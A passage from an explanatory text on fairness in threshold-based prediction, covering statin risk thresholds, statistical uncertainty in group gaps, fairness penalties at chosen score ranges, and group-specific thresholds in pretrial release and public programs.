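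For statins, the team adapted this measure by assuming that treatment reduces everyone's risk by 27.5%. A patient with a 7.5% risk therefore gains 2.1 percentage points from treatment. If 7.5% is the right threshold, the harms of treatment must also be equivalent to 2.1 points. A patient with a 10% risk gains 2.75 points, or about 0.7 after subtracting the harms. If a model scores this patient at 7%, the patient falls below the threshold and loses that 0.7-point benefit.

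No method consistently gave every group more net benefit than the standard model. Some did slightly better for particular groups, but only because their scores happened to be better calibrated at the threshold. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative beat the standard model for any group.

Strong penalties on differences in error rates made those rates nearly equal across racial groups but reduced net benefit for every group. The scores bunched around the average risk, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. This miscalibration generally reduced net benefit more than the model's poorer ranking of patients did. Adjusting the thresholds restored most of the lost net benefit but brought back differences in error rates at least as large as the standard model's. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration,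 because the standard model had slightly overestimated everyone's risk.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers should build calibrated models that predict well for every group, then choose thresholds based on the benefits and harms of treatment. Like Corbett-Davies and colleagues, they regard equal error rates and equal selection rates as misleading goals when base rates differ.

Their experiment supports this for statins, but their analysis assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate for every group and that any number of people can be treated. Neither assumption held for the care management program, where costs understated Black patients' illness and places were scarce. They also warn that a calibrated model may predict poorly for one group, as in the unequal-information example, and net benefit at that model's best threshold doesn't measure what a better model could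 have achieved.

Later clinical research still uses net benefit as the measure. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced and, if capacity is limited, plotting the trade-off between total net benefit and the net benefit of the group that gains least. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) build a smooth version of net benefit into model training.

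### New scores and a new threshold

In 2026, American guidelines on statins replaced the old risk equations with a set called PREVENT, which doesn't use race and generally gives lower estimates. The median ten-year risk among American adults is 6.0% under the old equations and 2.5% under PREVENT. At the same time, the guidelines lowered the main threshold for statins from 7.5% to 5%.

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the effects from a national health survey of 24,199 people. The new equations alone would reduce the number of adults taking statins or advised to take them by 10.4 million. The lower threshold would add back about 7.4 million, for a net fall of 3.0 million. A second, weaker class of recommendation applies from a ten-year risk of 3%, and also to people under 60 with a 30-year risk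 of at least 10%. With this class included, the number would instead rise by 20.8 million.

| Group | Change at the main threshold (percentage points) | Change with the weaker recommendation included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black adults | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White adults | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian adults | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |

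Black adults lose the most at the main threshold and gain the least with the weaker recommendation. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old equations assigned Black adults a higher baseline risk. Whether the change corrects an old error or introduces a new one depends on how well PREVENT is calibrated for Black adults with scores near 5%. Diao and colleagues counted recommendations and didn't test this calibration. It is worth checking because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans and are less likely to get the statins that guidelines recommend.

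### How much chance can do

A survey of 24,199 people can detect shifts of a percentage point or two, but many organisations have far fewer decisions to audit. Suppose a company selects 10 of 1,000 people in group A and 5 of 1,000 in group B. The selection rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the 95% interval for the gap extends

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.005 × 0.995/1,000) = 0.0076

on either side. The gap is therefore 0.5 points give or take 0.76, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of 0.26 points for B to a lead of 1.26 points for A. The selection ratio is 0.5, far below four-fifths, but its interval runs from about 0.17 to 1.46.

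The formula is rough with such small numbers, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the true rates were equal, 15 selections would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time. The company would need around 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

Selecting fewer people narrows the interval for the gap but widens the interval for the ratio. If the company selected half of each group instead, the interval for the gap would widen to ±4.4 points, while the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 0.92 and 1.09. A reported gap of half a point at a high threshold may therefore seem precise, even though the data can't show whether one group's chances are half the other's or the same.

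Checking local calibration is harder still, because only people near the threshold provide evidence. If a group of 1,000 has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, about 40 of them score between 0.48 and 0.52. The share of those 40 who have the outcome has a 95% confidence interval of about ±15 percentage points. With that margin, an evaluator could detect that people scoring 0.5 have a risk of 0.7, but not that they have a risk of 0.55. Yet scores that are 0.05 too low around the threshold would lower the group's selection rate by five percentage points.

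### The margin condition

The intervals for the gap are calculated with the model held fixed, so they account for random variation in the test sample but not in the training data. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, ask whether accurate decisions based on a given kind of data would differ between groups, regardless of which model an organisation trained. To answer that, they must also account for errors in the estimated risks.

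Errors in the scores are manageable when the disparity is measured as the difference between the groups' average risks. Targeted learning, a statistical method, compares the predictions with the outcomes of new people and uses the discrepancies to correct the estimate of that difference. In simulations, intervals that treated the model as fixed often missed the true difference. Testing more people could make them miss more often, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

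A threshold causes a new problem, since a tiny error in someone's estimated risk can reverse a decision. Rudoler and colleagues therefore need a limit on how many people are close to it. Write D for a person's true risk given the information available and c for the threshold. The margin condition requires that, in each group and for every small distance ε,

P(|D − c| ≤ ε) ≤ C × ε^κ,

where C and κ are positive constants. The share of people within ε of the threshold must therefore shrink at least as fast as some power of ε. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, these are the only people who can get the wrong decision.

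In the unequal-information example with a threshold of 0.5, 2% of A and 4% of B are within 0.01 of the threshold. Halving the distance halves both shares, so the condition holds with κ = 1. But if B's estimates near the threshold were all 0.01 too low, its selection rate would fall by two percentage points. That is more than the standard error of 1.6 points from testing 1,000 people, and the usual confidence interval does not account for this drop.

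The interval is reliable only if the errors in the estimated risks also shrink fast enough. With κ = 1, the largest error must shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of people tested. Errors from a training sample of m people usually shrink no faster than 1/√m, so the training sample would have to be much larger than the test sample. If people are rarer near the threshold and κ is 2, the largest error only has to shrink faster than 1/n^¼. If nobody is within some fixed distance of the threshold, it only has to approach zero, at any speed.

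These requirements are easy to overlook because the results look the same whether or not they are met. In the Adult census data, Rudoler and colleagues estimate that men's selection rate is 17.6 points higher than women's at a threshold of 0.5, with an interval from 16.6 to 18.6. They get the same interval when they treat the model as fixed, because the margin condition lets them ignore errors in the estimated risks. They do allow for these errors when they estimate the difference in average risk, and that interval is about 40% wider than the one they get by treating the model as fixed. They have not verified the margin condition for these data and say that it may fail in practice.

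An organisation can gauge the risk that score errors will change decisions by counting the people in each group who score close to the threshold. It can also retrain the model on resampled data and see how many decisions change, though this takes a lot of computing.

At a high threshold, an error in the scores can change fewer decisions but remove a larger share of a group's places. In the unequal-risk example, scores in B that are 0.01 too low reduce its selection rate by about one percentage point at a threshold of 0.5 and by 0.2 points at 0.9. But B's selection rate is 25% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.9, so the error removes 4% of the group's places at the lower threshold and 19% at the higher one.

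## Training a model to be fair only where decisions are made

Changing a score changes a decision only if the score crosses the threshold, so a developer who wants to narrow a gap between groups can focus on the range of scores where the threshold will fall. The developer adds a training penalty for differences between the groups in that range and ignores differences elsewhere. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, developed a method of this kind for error rates, and De Vos and colleagues developed one for selection rates.

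### The ROC curve and the area under it

A ROC curve shows how well scores separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. With the ten customers from the first example, a threshold of 0.65 selects three of the five leavers and none of the five stayers, which gives a point at a false positive rate of 0 and a true positive rate of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds two stayers, so the curve moves right to (0.4, 0.6). A threshold of 0.35 also selects the other two leavers, and the curve rises to (0.4, 1).

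The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer. The ten customers form 25 leaver-stayer pairs, and the leaver has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.84. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

Several researchers have proposed calling scores fair if an AUC is the same for both groups. There are many versions, because the pairs of people an AUC compares can come from the same group or from different groups. All of them average over the whole ROC curve, so they can miss a large gap between groups at the thresholds an organisation uses. In the unequal-risk example, the AUC is 0.83 within A and 0.80 within B, but at a threshold of 0.5 the true positive rate is 75% for A and 50% for B.

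Vogel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that lends to applicants who score above a threshold. Applicants who would default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Applicants who would repay have the same chance in both groups of scoring higher than a defaulter, so the two AUCs are equal. But most repayers in one group score above 0.8 and a few score low, while the repayers' scores in the other group are spread between about 0.5 and 1.

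At a threshold of 0.85, the bank turns down 30% of the repayers in the first group and 60% in the second. The true positive rates are therefore 70% and 40%, although the false positive rates are identical. Only at a threshold of 0.72 does the bank turn down the same share of repayers in both groups, 20%. At that threshold, about a quarter of the people who would default also get loans, which the bank may not be able to afford.

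If two ROC curves are continuous and have equal areas, they must cross somewhere. That guarantees a threshold at which the groups are treated equally in some respect, but the developer can't choose where it is.

### Constraints at chosen points

Vogel and colleagues give the developer that choice. Set the threshold so that a share α of the repayers in group A pass, and write g(α) for the share of B's repayers who pass the same threshold. The difference,

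Δ(α) = g(α) − α,

is the gap in true positive rates at that threshold. If A is the group with the higher scores in the bank's example, α is 0.7 at a threshold of 0.85 and Δ is −0.3. The same calculation for people who would default gives the gap in false positive rates.

Requiring both gaps to be zero at every threshold would often ruin the ranking. The developer instead chooses a few values of α that cover the thresholds the bank might use, and trains the model to maximize

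AUC − Σ λₖ |Δ(αₖ)|,

where each λₖ sets the weight of the penalty at one point. A bank that will use only high thresholds can choose points between 0 and the highest true positive rate it expects. It can estimate that rate by first training a model with no penalties.

A few points can be enough because the gap can't change arbitrarily fast between them. Suppose b and B are the lowest and highest densities of scores anywhere on the scale. If the gaps at the chosen points are no larger than ε, Vogel and colleagues prove that the gap between two neighboring points is at most

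ε + (B + b)/(2b) × the distance between the points.

This guarantee is loose. If the highest density is twice the lowest and the points are 1/8 apart, it allows a gap of ε plus 19 percentage points. It also requires some people at every score, so it doesn't cover the unequal-information example, where nobody in B scores below 0.25 or above 0.75.

Vogel and colleagues tested the method with small neural networks on four public datasets. They penalised gaps in both error rates at α = 1/8 and α = 1/4, and compared the results with ordinary training and with training for equal AUCs, using a version of the equal-AUC criterion chosen to suit each dataset. The table covers the three larger datasets. The groups are Black and other defendants in COMPAS, women and men in Adult, and clients aged 25 to 60 and all others in Bank, which records whether a bank's clients opened a deposit account.

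| Data | Training | AUC | False positive gap at 1/8 | False positive gap at 1/4 | True positive gap at 1/8 | True positive gap at 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS | Equal AUCs | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | Chosen points | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
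| Adult | Equal AUCs | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Adult | Chosen points | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Bank | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Bank | Equal AUCs | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Bank | Chosen points | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The COMPAS result is the clearest success. With the ordinary model, a threshold that wrongly labels 25% of other defendants high risk would wrongly label 57% of Black defendants. Training for fairness at chosen points reduces this difference from 32 percentage points to 2, and the AUC falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. The AUC falls more on Adult, from 0.91 to 0.87. Training for equal AUCs lowers it less there, but more than doubles the true positive gap at 1/4, because high-earning women receive higher scores than high-earning men.

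Training for fairness at chosen points did not work on the Bank data. Vogel and colleagues report a true positive gap of 0.21 at α = 1/4, five times the ordinary model's, although they describe the groups' scores as equal in the high range, as they intended. The method penalises gaps but does not forbid them, so a developer has to check the result at the chosen points as well as between them.

Equalizing error rates also changes what the scores mean. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, the people selected from the group with the lower base rate have the outcome less often than those selected from the other group.

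### Aligning the top scores of each group

De Vos and colleagues penalise differences in selection rates instead. They train a neural network to minimise

(1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × unfairness.

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for inaccurate probabilities. For each customer, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the customer did. A customer who left adds 0.11 if the model gave them a 0.9 probability of leaving, and 2.30 if it gave them 0.1. When λ is 0, the model is trained on cross-entropy alone, as in ordinary training. A higher λ gives more weight to equal treatment of the groups.

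Peeperkorn and De Vos used the same formula in 2024, but over the whole range of scores. Their unfairness term was the 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, which equals ABCC. The newer method calculates this distance only for the top k% of scores in each group.

To choose k, De Vos and colleagues first train a model without the penalty. They apply it to a separate set of people and set k to the share of them, with both groups combined, who score above τ, the lowest threshold the organisation might use. They then train the model again, using cross-entropy alone for the first 15 passes through the data and adding the penalty after that. The delay lets the model first learn something about who will leave.

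In the unequal-risk example with τ = 0.8, 20% of A and 4% of B score above the threshold, which is 12% of everyone, so k is 12. The top 12% of scores range from 0.88 to 1 in A and from 0.65 to 1 in B. Within this top 12%, the scores of people with the same rank in their groups differ by 0.17 on average, and training is meant to reduce this average difference. If the difference reaches zero, any threshold that selects no more than 12% of each group selects equal shares of both.

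De Vos and colleagues tried the simpler approach of directly penalising differences between the groups' scores above τ. They divided these scores into bins and compared how many people from each group fell in each bin. Training was unstable, and even a very small λ pushed every score below τ. This is probably because the bins match perfectly when they are all empty, so the model can eliminate the penalty by selecting nobody. The model can't do this when the penalty compares the top k% of each group, because the top k% is never empty.

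The drawback is that the method covers a range of capacities instead of a range of thresholds. Suppose training in the unequal-risk example aligns the groups by raising the scores of B's top 12% to match A's and leaves everyone else's scores unchanged.

| Threshold | Selection gap before | Selection gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

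The unfairness term is now zero, but half of the gap remains at a threshold of 0.8, the bottom of the decision region. That threshold now selects 16% of everyone instead of 12%, so it reaches people whom the penalty didn't cover. De Vos and colleagues accept that their method is only a proxy for parity above τ. An organisation can check for this problem by counting how many people the new model places above τ.

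If a larger budget lowers the threshold to 0.5, below the region, the gap is as wide as it was before training, because the method does not limit the gap there.

### The experiments

De Vos and colleagues compared their method with whole-range training on three datasets, grouping people by sex in each. TelecomKaggle is the relabelled data on 7,032 phone customers. About a quarter of each sex had left. The researchers used a model to rank the stayers of one sex by their estimated chance of leaving, then relabelled the top 25%, 50% or 75% as leavers. Judging by the published class shares, this raised the recorded share of leavers of that sex to about 45%, 63% or 82%. Churn is a private dataset of 44,942 customers, and Adult covers 32,561 people.

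For each method, they trained models with 20 values of λ, from 0 to 0.95. They tuned the other settings, such as the number of layers, for λ = 0 and kept them fixed throughout, so neither method benefited from extra tuning. On TelecomKaggle, they used decision regions starting at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8.

They measured unfairness with ABPC_τ and ABCC_τ, the restricted versions of the two area measures. They measured prediction quality with the area under part of the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (the true positive rate) as the threshold changes. They included only the part of the curve for thresholds above τ. A model could score well on precision alone by flagging only a handful of near-certain leavers, or on recall alone by flagging too many people.

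For each method, they then kept the models that no other model using that method beat on both fairness and prediction quality. On all three datasets, training within the region gave better combinations of fairness and prediction quality than whole-range training. On TelecomKaggle and Churn, it reduced unfairness substantially with little loss of prediction quality, and some models beat the ordinary model on both. On Adult, even a small λ made predictions worse, though whole-range training worsened them more.

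The advantage of training within the region depended on how much unfairness there was to remove and how small the region was. With 25% of the stayers relabelled, the two methods performed about equally well. With 50% or 75%, training within the region did better, and its advantage grew as τ rose from 0.5 to 0.8. This growth makes sense because the two methods are identical when τ is 0, and as τ rises, more of the whole-range penalty applies to scores that never affect a decision.

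### How strong is the evidence?

The evaluation somewhat favors the new method because ABCC_τ measures nearly the same thing as the penalty that the method minimizes. De Vos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may partly explain why the method's lead on TelecomKaggle and Churn is larger with ABCC_τ than with ABPC_τ. The overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the method also leads on ABPC_τ. The curves comparing the methods have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are due to chance.

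The TelecomKaggle results have a more serious problem. The researchers relabelled customers before splitting the data, so the test set, like the training set, includes customers falsely labelled as having left. A model that correctly predicted who left would do badly on this test. Part of the reported loss in prediction quality therefore comes from no longer reproducing the bias. The finding that the advantage grows with bias comes entirely from these data.

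The measure of prediction quality depends on both how high the scores are and how well they rank people. Suppose scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and τ is 0.7. The area under the partial curve is 0.47. If a developer replaces every score with its square root, the ranking stays the same, but everyone with an original score above 0.49 now scores above 0.7, and the area rises to 0.67. A training method that tends to lower scores would look worse on this measure even if it ranked people just as well. A company with a fixed number of discounts cares only about the ranking, so it would need to compare methods using the same number of discounts for each.

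At equal capacity, whole-range parity doesn't have to lead to worse decisions than regional parity. If the model can use group membership, it can raise or lower each group's scores without changing anyone's rank within the group. With complete parity, 10% capacity then means selecting the top 10% of each group, whether or not the scores also match below the cutoff. The regional method's advantage must therefore have another source, which could be partial corrections, the limits of training, or models that reach parity by disturbing the ranking within groups. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

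De Vos and colleagues tested only demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates but can leave or create other gaps. In the unequal-risk example at 12% capacity, a shared threshold selects 36% of the people in A who have the outcome and 10% of those in B. Selecting 12% of each group changes these figures to 23% and 28%, so A now has the lower true positive rate. Someone who wanted equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates, would need a different penalty.

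The new scores are also no longer probabilities. In the same example, the people in B whose scores rise to 0.88 have a true risk of about 0.65. An organisation that derives its threshold from costs and benefits would offer them the resource even when the expected gain is negative. De Vos and colleagues note that demographic parity conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, but they didn't measure how far their method moves scores from true risks. This matters less to an organisation that only ranks people to fill its places.

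### Later variants

Other researchers have since adopted parts of this approach. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires demographic parity only above a chosen value or quantile of the predictions. Its examples include patients with high predicted risk and applicants at the top of the list for subsidized housing. Like De Vos and colleagues' paper, it presents as a main benefit that accuracy falls less than when parity is required across the whole range of predictions.

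*findr* (2026), a method for credit decisions, still applies its penalty across the whole range of scores, but it can target error rates by comparing the groups' scores separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted. If the groups have the same distribution of scores among repayers, their true positive rates are equal at every threshold. The same match among defaulters makes their false positive rates equal. According to the paper, such a penalty reduces the need for corrections at particular thresholds but doesn't guarantee a given level of fairness at each one. De Vos and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee this either, since both methods trade fairness against accuracy and stop short of complete parity.

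### Retraining for each threshold

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests a different strategy, in which the developer fixes one threshold before training. Its method, SAFER, penalises differences in true positive rates across groups defined by several characteristics at once. Many of these groups are small, so the method gives little weight to differences that could be due to chance.

Training requires a quantity that changes gradually, but a decision jumps from no to yes at the threshold. SAFER replaces the jump with a steep curve. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.55 counts as 0.73 of a selection and a score of 0.7 counts as 0.98. The simpler method of comparing average scores can miss a gap in selection rates, as it did for the language models that ranked CVs. When the researchers used raw scores instead of the steep curve on the Adult data, cross-entropy was about 0.14 higher at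 the same low level of unfairness.

They then retrained SAFER five times for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared it with an ordinary model at the same threshold. The table gives the change in unfairness. Unfairness here is the average size of the gaps after subtracting what chance could explain.

| Threshold | Adult: change (points) | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: change (points) | COMPAS: accuracy |
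| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −1.3 | 78% | −0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.7 | 84% | −13.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 84% | −8.4 | 63% |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 84% | −6.9 | 53% |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | 79% | −5.1 | 51% |

On Adult, the improvement is small but fairly steady. On a third dataset, German Credit, there was little measurable unfairness to remove. The improvements on COMPAS look much larger, but giving every defendant the same result would be 50% accurate, and SAFER is only slightly more accurate than that at every threshold except 0.5. Much of the improvement at the other thresholds may therefore come from putting nearly everyone on the same side of the threshold, which is how De Vos and colleagues' direct penalty failed. The scores on COMPAS still carried information that was hardly reflected in the decisions, since cross-entropy stayed between 0.615 and 0.643, compared with 0.693 for a model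 that gives everyone a score of 0.5.

Retraining shows that a method can work at different thresholds if the developer knows the threshold in advance, but not how one trained model behaves when the threshold moves. De Vos and colleagues set out to solve this second problem.

### One model at 25 thresholds

In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) kept the model fixed while they changed the threshold. Their method, counterfactual averaging, requires no training. It runs an existing model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected characteristic, and averages the two scores. For example, a woman who scores 0.4, but would score 0.6 if she were recorded as a man, gets 0.5.

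Arévalo and Oliva audited three kinds of model on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit at 25 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. In nearly all nine combinations of model and dataset, averaging reduced the gap in selection rates across the thresholds with little change in accuracy. Another correction, calibrated equalized odds, achieved smaller gaps at some thresholds but was often less accurate and less stable. They report these results only as graphs.

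How much averaging helps depends on the model. In the main results on the Adult dataset, it cut the gap between women and men from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 points for a random forest. Averaging removes the direct effect of the protected characteristic but leaves the effect of everything correlated with it, such as marital status or education. If a model doesn't use the characteristic at all, like the German jobseeker models trained without gender or nationality, the two scores being averaged are identical, so averaging changes nothing.

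## Changing the threshold to reduce disparity

An organisation can also narrow a gap between groups by changing the decision threshold while keeping the same model and scores. It can set a different threshold for each group, or take the gap into account when choosing a single threshold for everyone.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise almost any rate. As a group's threshold rises from 0 to 1, its selection rate falls from 100% to zero, so the organisation can choose a threshold that gives the rate it wants. It can set true or false positive rates the same way. With a shared threshold, there may be no useful value at which the groups' rates are equal. In the unequal-risk example, group A has the higher selection rate at every threshold between 0 and 1.

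### A threshold for each group

The table shows what separate thresholds do in the unequal-risk example when there are places for 10% of people.

| Rule | A's threshold | B's threshold | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Correct selections, share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared threshold | 0.83 | 0.83 | 17.1% | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.87 | 0.74 | 13.2% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
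| Equal true positive rates | 0.89 | 0.70 | 11.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Equal selection rates | 0.90 | 0.68 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.7% |

With 1,000 people in each group, equalizing selection rates moves 71 of the 200 places from A to B and reduces the number of correct selections from 182 to 174. The loss is small because most of the people who swap places have similar risks. The first place goes from someone in A with a score of 0.83 to someone in B with almost the same score, which barely changes the expected number of correct selections. The last goes from someone with a score of 0.90 to someone with a score of 0.68, which lowers the expected number by 0.22. Because the early swaps lower it least, closing half of the gap loses only about two correct selections, a quarter of the full loss.

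The people affected may see it differently, because someone in B with a score of 0.70 gets a place and someone in A with a score of 0.85 doesn't.

### The most accurate rule for a given gap

An organisation may be willing to accept some gap, and there is a formula for the best thresholds in that case. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, restate it for an organisation that wants to be right as often as possible while keeping the selection gap at or below a limit δ. Converted to probabilities, the thresholds are

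1/2 + t/(2p₁) for the group with the higher selection rate, and

1/2 − t/(2p₀) for the other group,

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. The number t is zero if the gap is already within the limit. Otherwise it is just large enough to bring the gap down to δ. No other rule that meets the limit is more accurate, provided that the scores are the true probabilities and don't pile up at single values.

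In the unequal-risk example the groups are the same size, so the thresholds are simply 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t.

| Largest gap allowed | A's threshold | B's threshold | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit (actual gap 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 74.5% |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 73.5% |

If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further, because changing decisions for a given share of a smaller group affects fewer people. When one group is a tenth of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other's.

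The gap shrinks steadily as t grows, so a computer can find the right t quickly by trial and error. The organisation can therefore change δ after training, whereas a penalty built into training requires a new model each time.

### Pretrial release in Florida

The best-known estimate of what is lost by using group thresholds comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. They studied pretrial detention, which prevents some violent crime but has drawbacks of its own. They prove that the best rule is one threshold for everybody when there is no fairness requirement, and a separate threshold for each group when detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across groups.

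For equal detention rates, the proof is that whatever share of a group the court detains, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members. For equal false positive rates, suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group and releases the same number of high-risk ones. Swapping them reduces the number of people detained who would not have committed a violent crime, so the court can detain more people before the false positive rate returns to its old level. At that point, the number of wrongly detained people is the same as before, but the court detains more people who would have committed a violent crime.

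To estimate the tradeoff, they used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.73. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored at 5 or more.

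Under a shared threshold, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%. The table shows the results of requiring different kinds of equality.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a shared threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
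| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. They are based on arrests as a measure of crime, so any bias in whom the police arrest affects them too. They also include only the immediate effects of a decision, not any effect of detention on a person's later life.

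### Four programs with few places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found a much smaller trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It tested separate thresholds for each group in four settings where an organisation can help only some of the people or places that need it.

| Setting | Places | Groups compared |
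| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose, California | Part of about 4,500 properties | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
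| Help for teachers' funding requests at risk of failing, on the website DonorsChoose | 1,000 requests | Poorer and less poor schools |

The first three came from work with government agencies. The fourth was an exercise with public data.

To equalize true positive rates, the researchers first ranked each group separately. For each person, they calculated the share of the group's true cases that the program would find if it selected that person and everyone ranked above them. They then merged the groups into one list ordered by that share, lowest first, and selected people from the top until the places were filled. This determined how many places each group received. In one case, they set these numbers using one year's data and tested them on people from a later period.

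Before the adjustment, the true positive rate in the jail data was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in the student data the disparity was as large as 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities in all four settings. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in each, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Rodolfa and colleagues also varied the number of places in the jail data, and precision stayed practically the same for every number they tried.

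The results varied more over time for small groups. In Johnson County, the white rate had been 40–100% higher than the Black rate, and the adjustment brought the two close together in later periods. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the data, and the ratio between the white and Hispanic rates also improved but varied much more between periods.

### Why the estimates differ

The two findings are compatible. The loss from a fairness requirement depends on how many places it reallocates and how much the people who gain places differ in risk from those who lose them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' proof doesn't establish the size of that loss.

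The two results differ partly because they use different denominators. The Florida estimate divides the loss by all the violent crime committed by people who were released, while the other study divides it by the number of people selected. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants and 100 of the 700 it releases commit a violent crime. A 9% increase is then nine more crimes, or three percentage points of precision among the 300 detainees. In El Salvador, a loss of one percentage point among 10,000 places is 100 students. Rodolfa and colleagues' data covered about 300,000 students a year. If 15% of them dropped out, the low end of the national range, the program would miss at least 35,000 dropouts, and missing 100 more would add less than 0.3% to that number. The Florida loss is probably still larger by either measure.

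The loss of precision also depends on the fairness requirement. In the unequal-risk example at 10% capacity, requiring equal selection rates lowers precision from 91% to 87%, while requiring equal true positive rates lowers it to 88%.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two further reasons but tested neither. The first is that programs with few places have high thresholds, and people who need help are common on both sides of a high threshold, so moving it slightly reaches enough of them to equalise the rates. The second is that their models may have predicted about equally well for each group. Sakata and Fukuchi prove a result close to the first idea. They show that using separate thresholds for each group loses less accuracy when people are concentrated near the thresholds of the fully equal rule.

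However, scarcity alone doesn't make the loss from equalizing true positive rates small. In the unequal-risk example, equalizing them reduces the number of correct selections by 1.2% at 50% capacity, 3.2% at 10% and 1.9% at 1%.

Another possible explanation is that the models were imprecise. If the people ranked 400th and 600th are equally likely to need help, swapping them doesn't change the expected number of correct selections. In three of the four settings, the models were only about twice as precise as random selection. If a model underestimates one group's risk near the threshold, moving places to that group can even increase the number of correct selections. An organisation can check which case applies by comparing each group's outcomes just above and just below its threshold.

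### Choosing one threshold for everyone

Changing a shared threshold is an imprecise way to close a gap between groups. Suppose the phone company's customers have the scores in the unequal-information example. A wasted discount costs the company €20 and a useful one gains it €60, so the most profitable threshold is 0.25.

| Rule | A's threshold | B's threshold | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Gain per customer |
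| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most profitable | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 100% | €21.25 |
| Shared, moved to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | €17.50 |
| Shared, offer to everyone | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | €20.00 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.17 | 0.33 | 83% | 83% | €20.83 |

The cheapest way to reach equal selection rates with a shared threshold is to send everyone a discount, which costs €1.25 per customer. Separate thresholds cost a third as much. Still, this company can at least choose where to set a shared threshold. If it had a fixed number of places to allocate, that number would determine the threshold.

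Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, show how much this matters. They look for the shared threshold t that minimises

α × FNR(t) + β × FPR(t) + γ × Δ(t),

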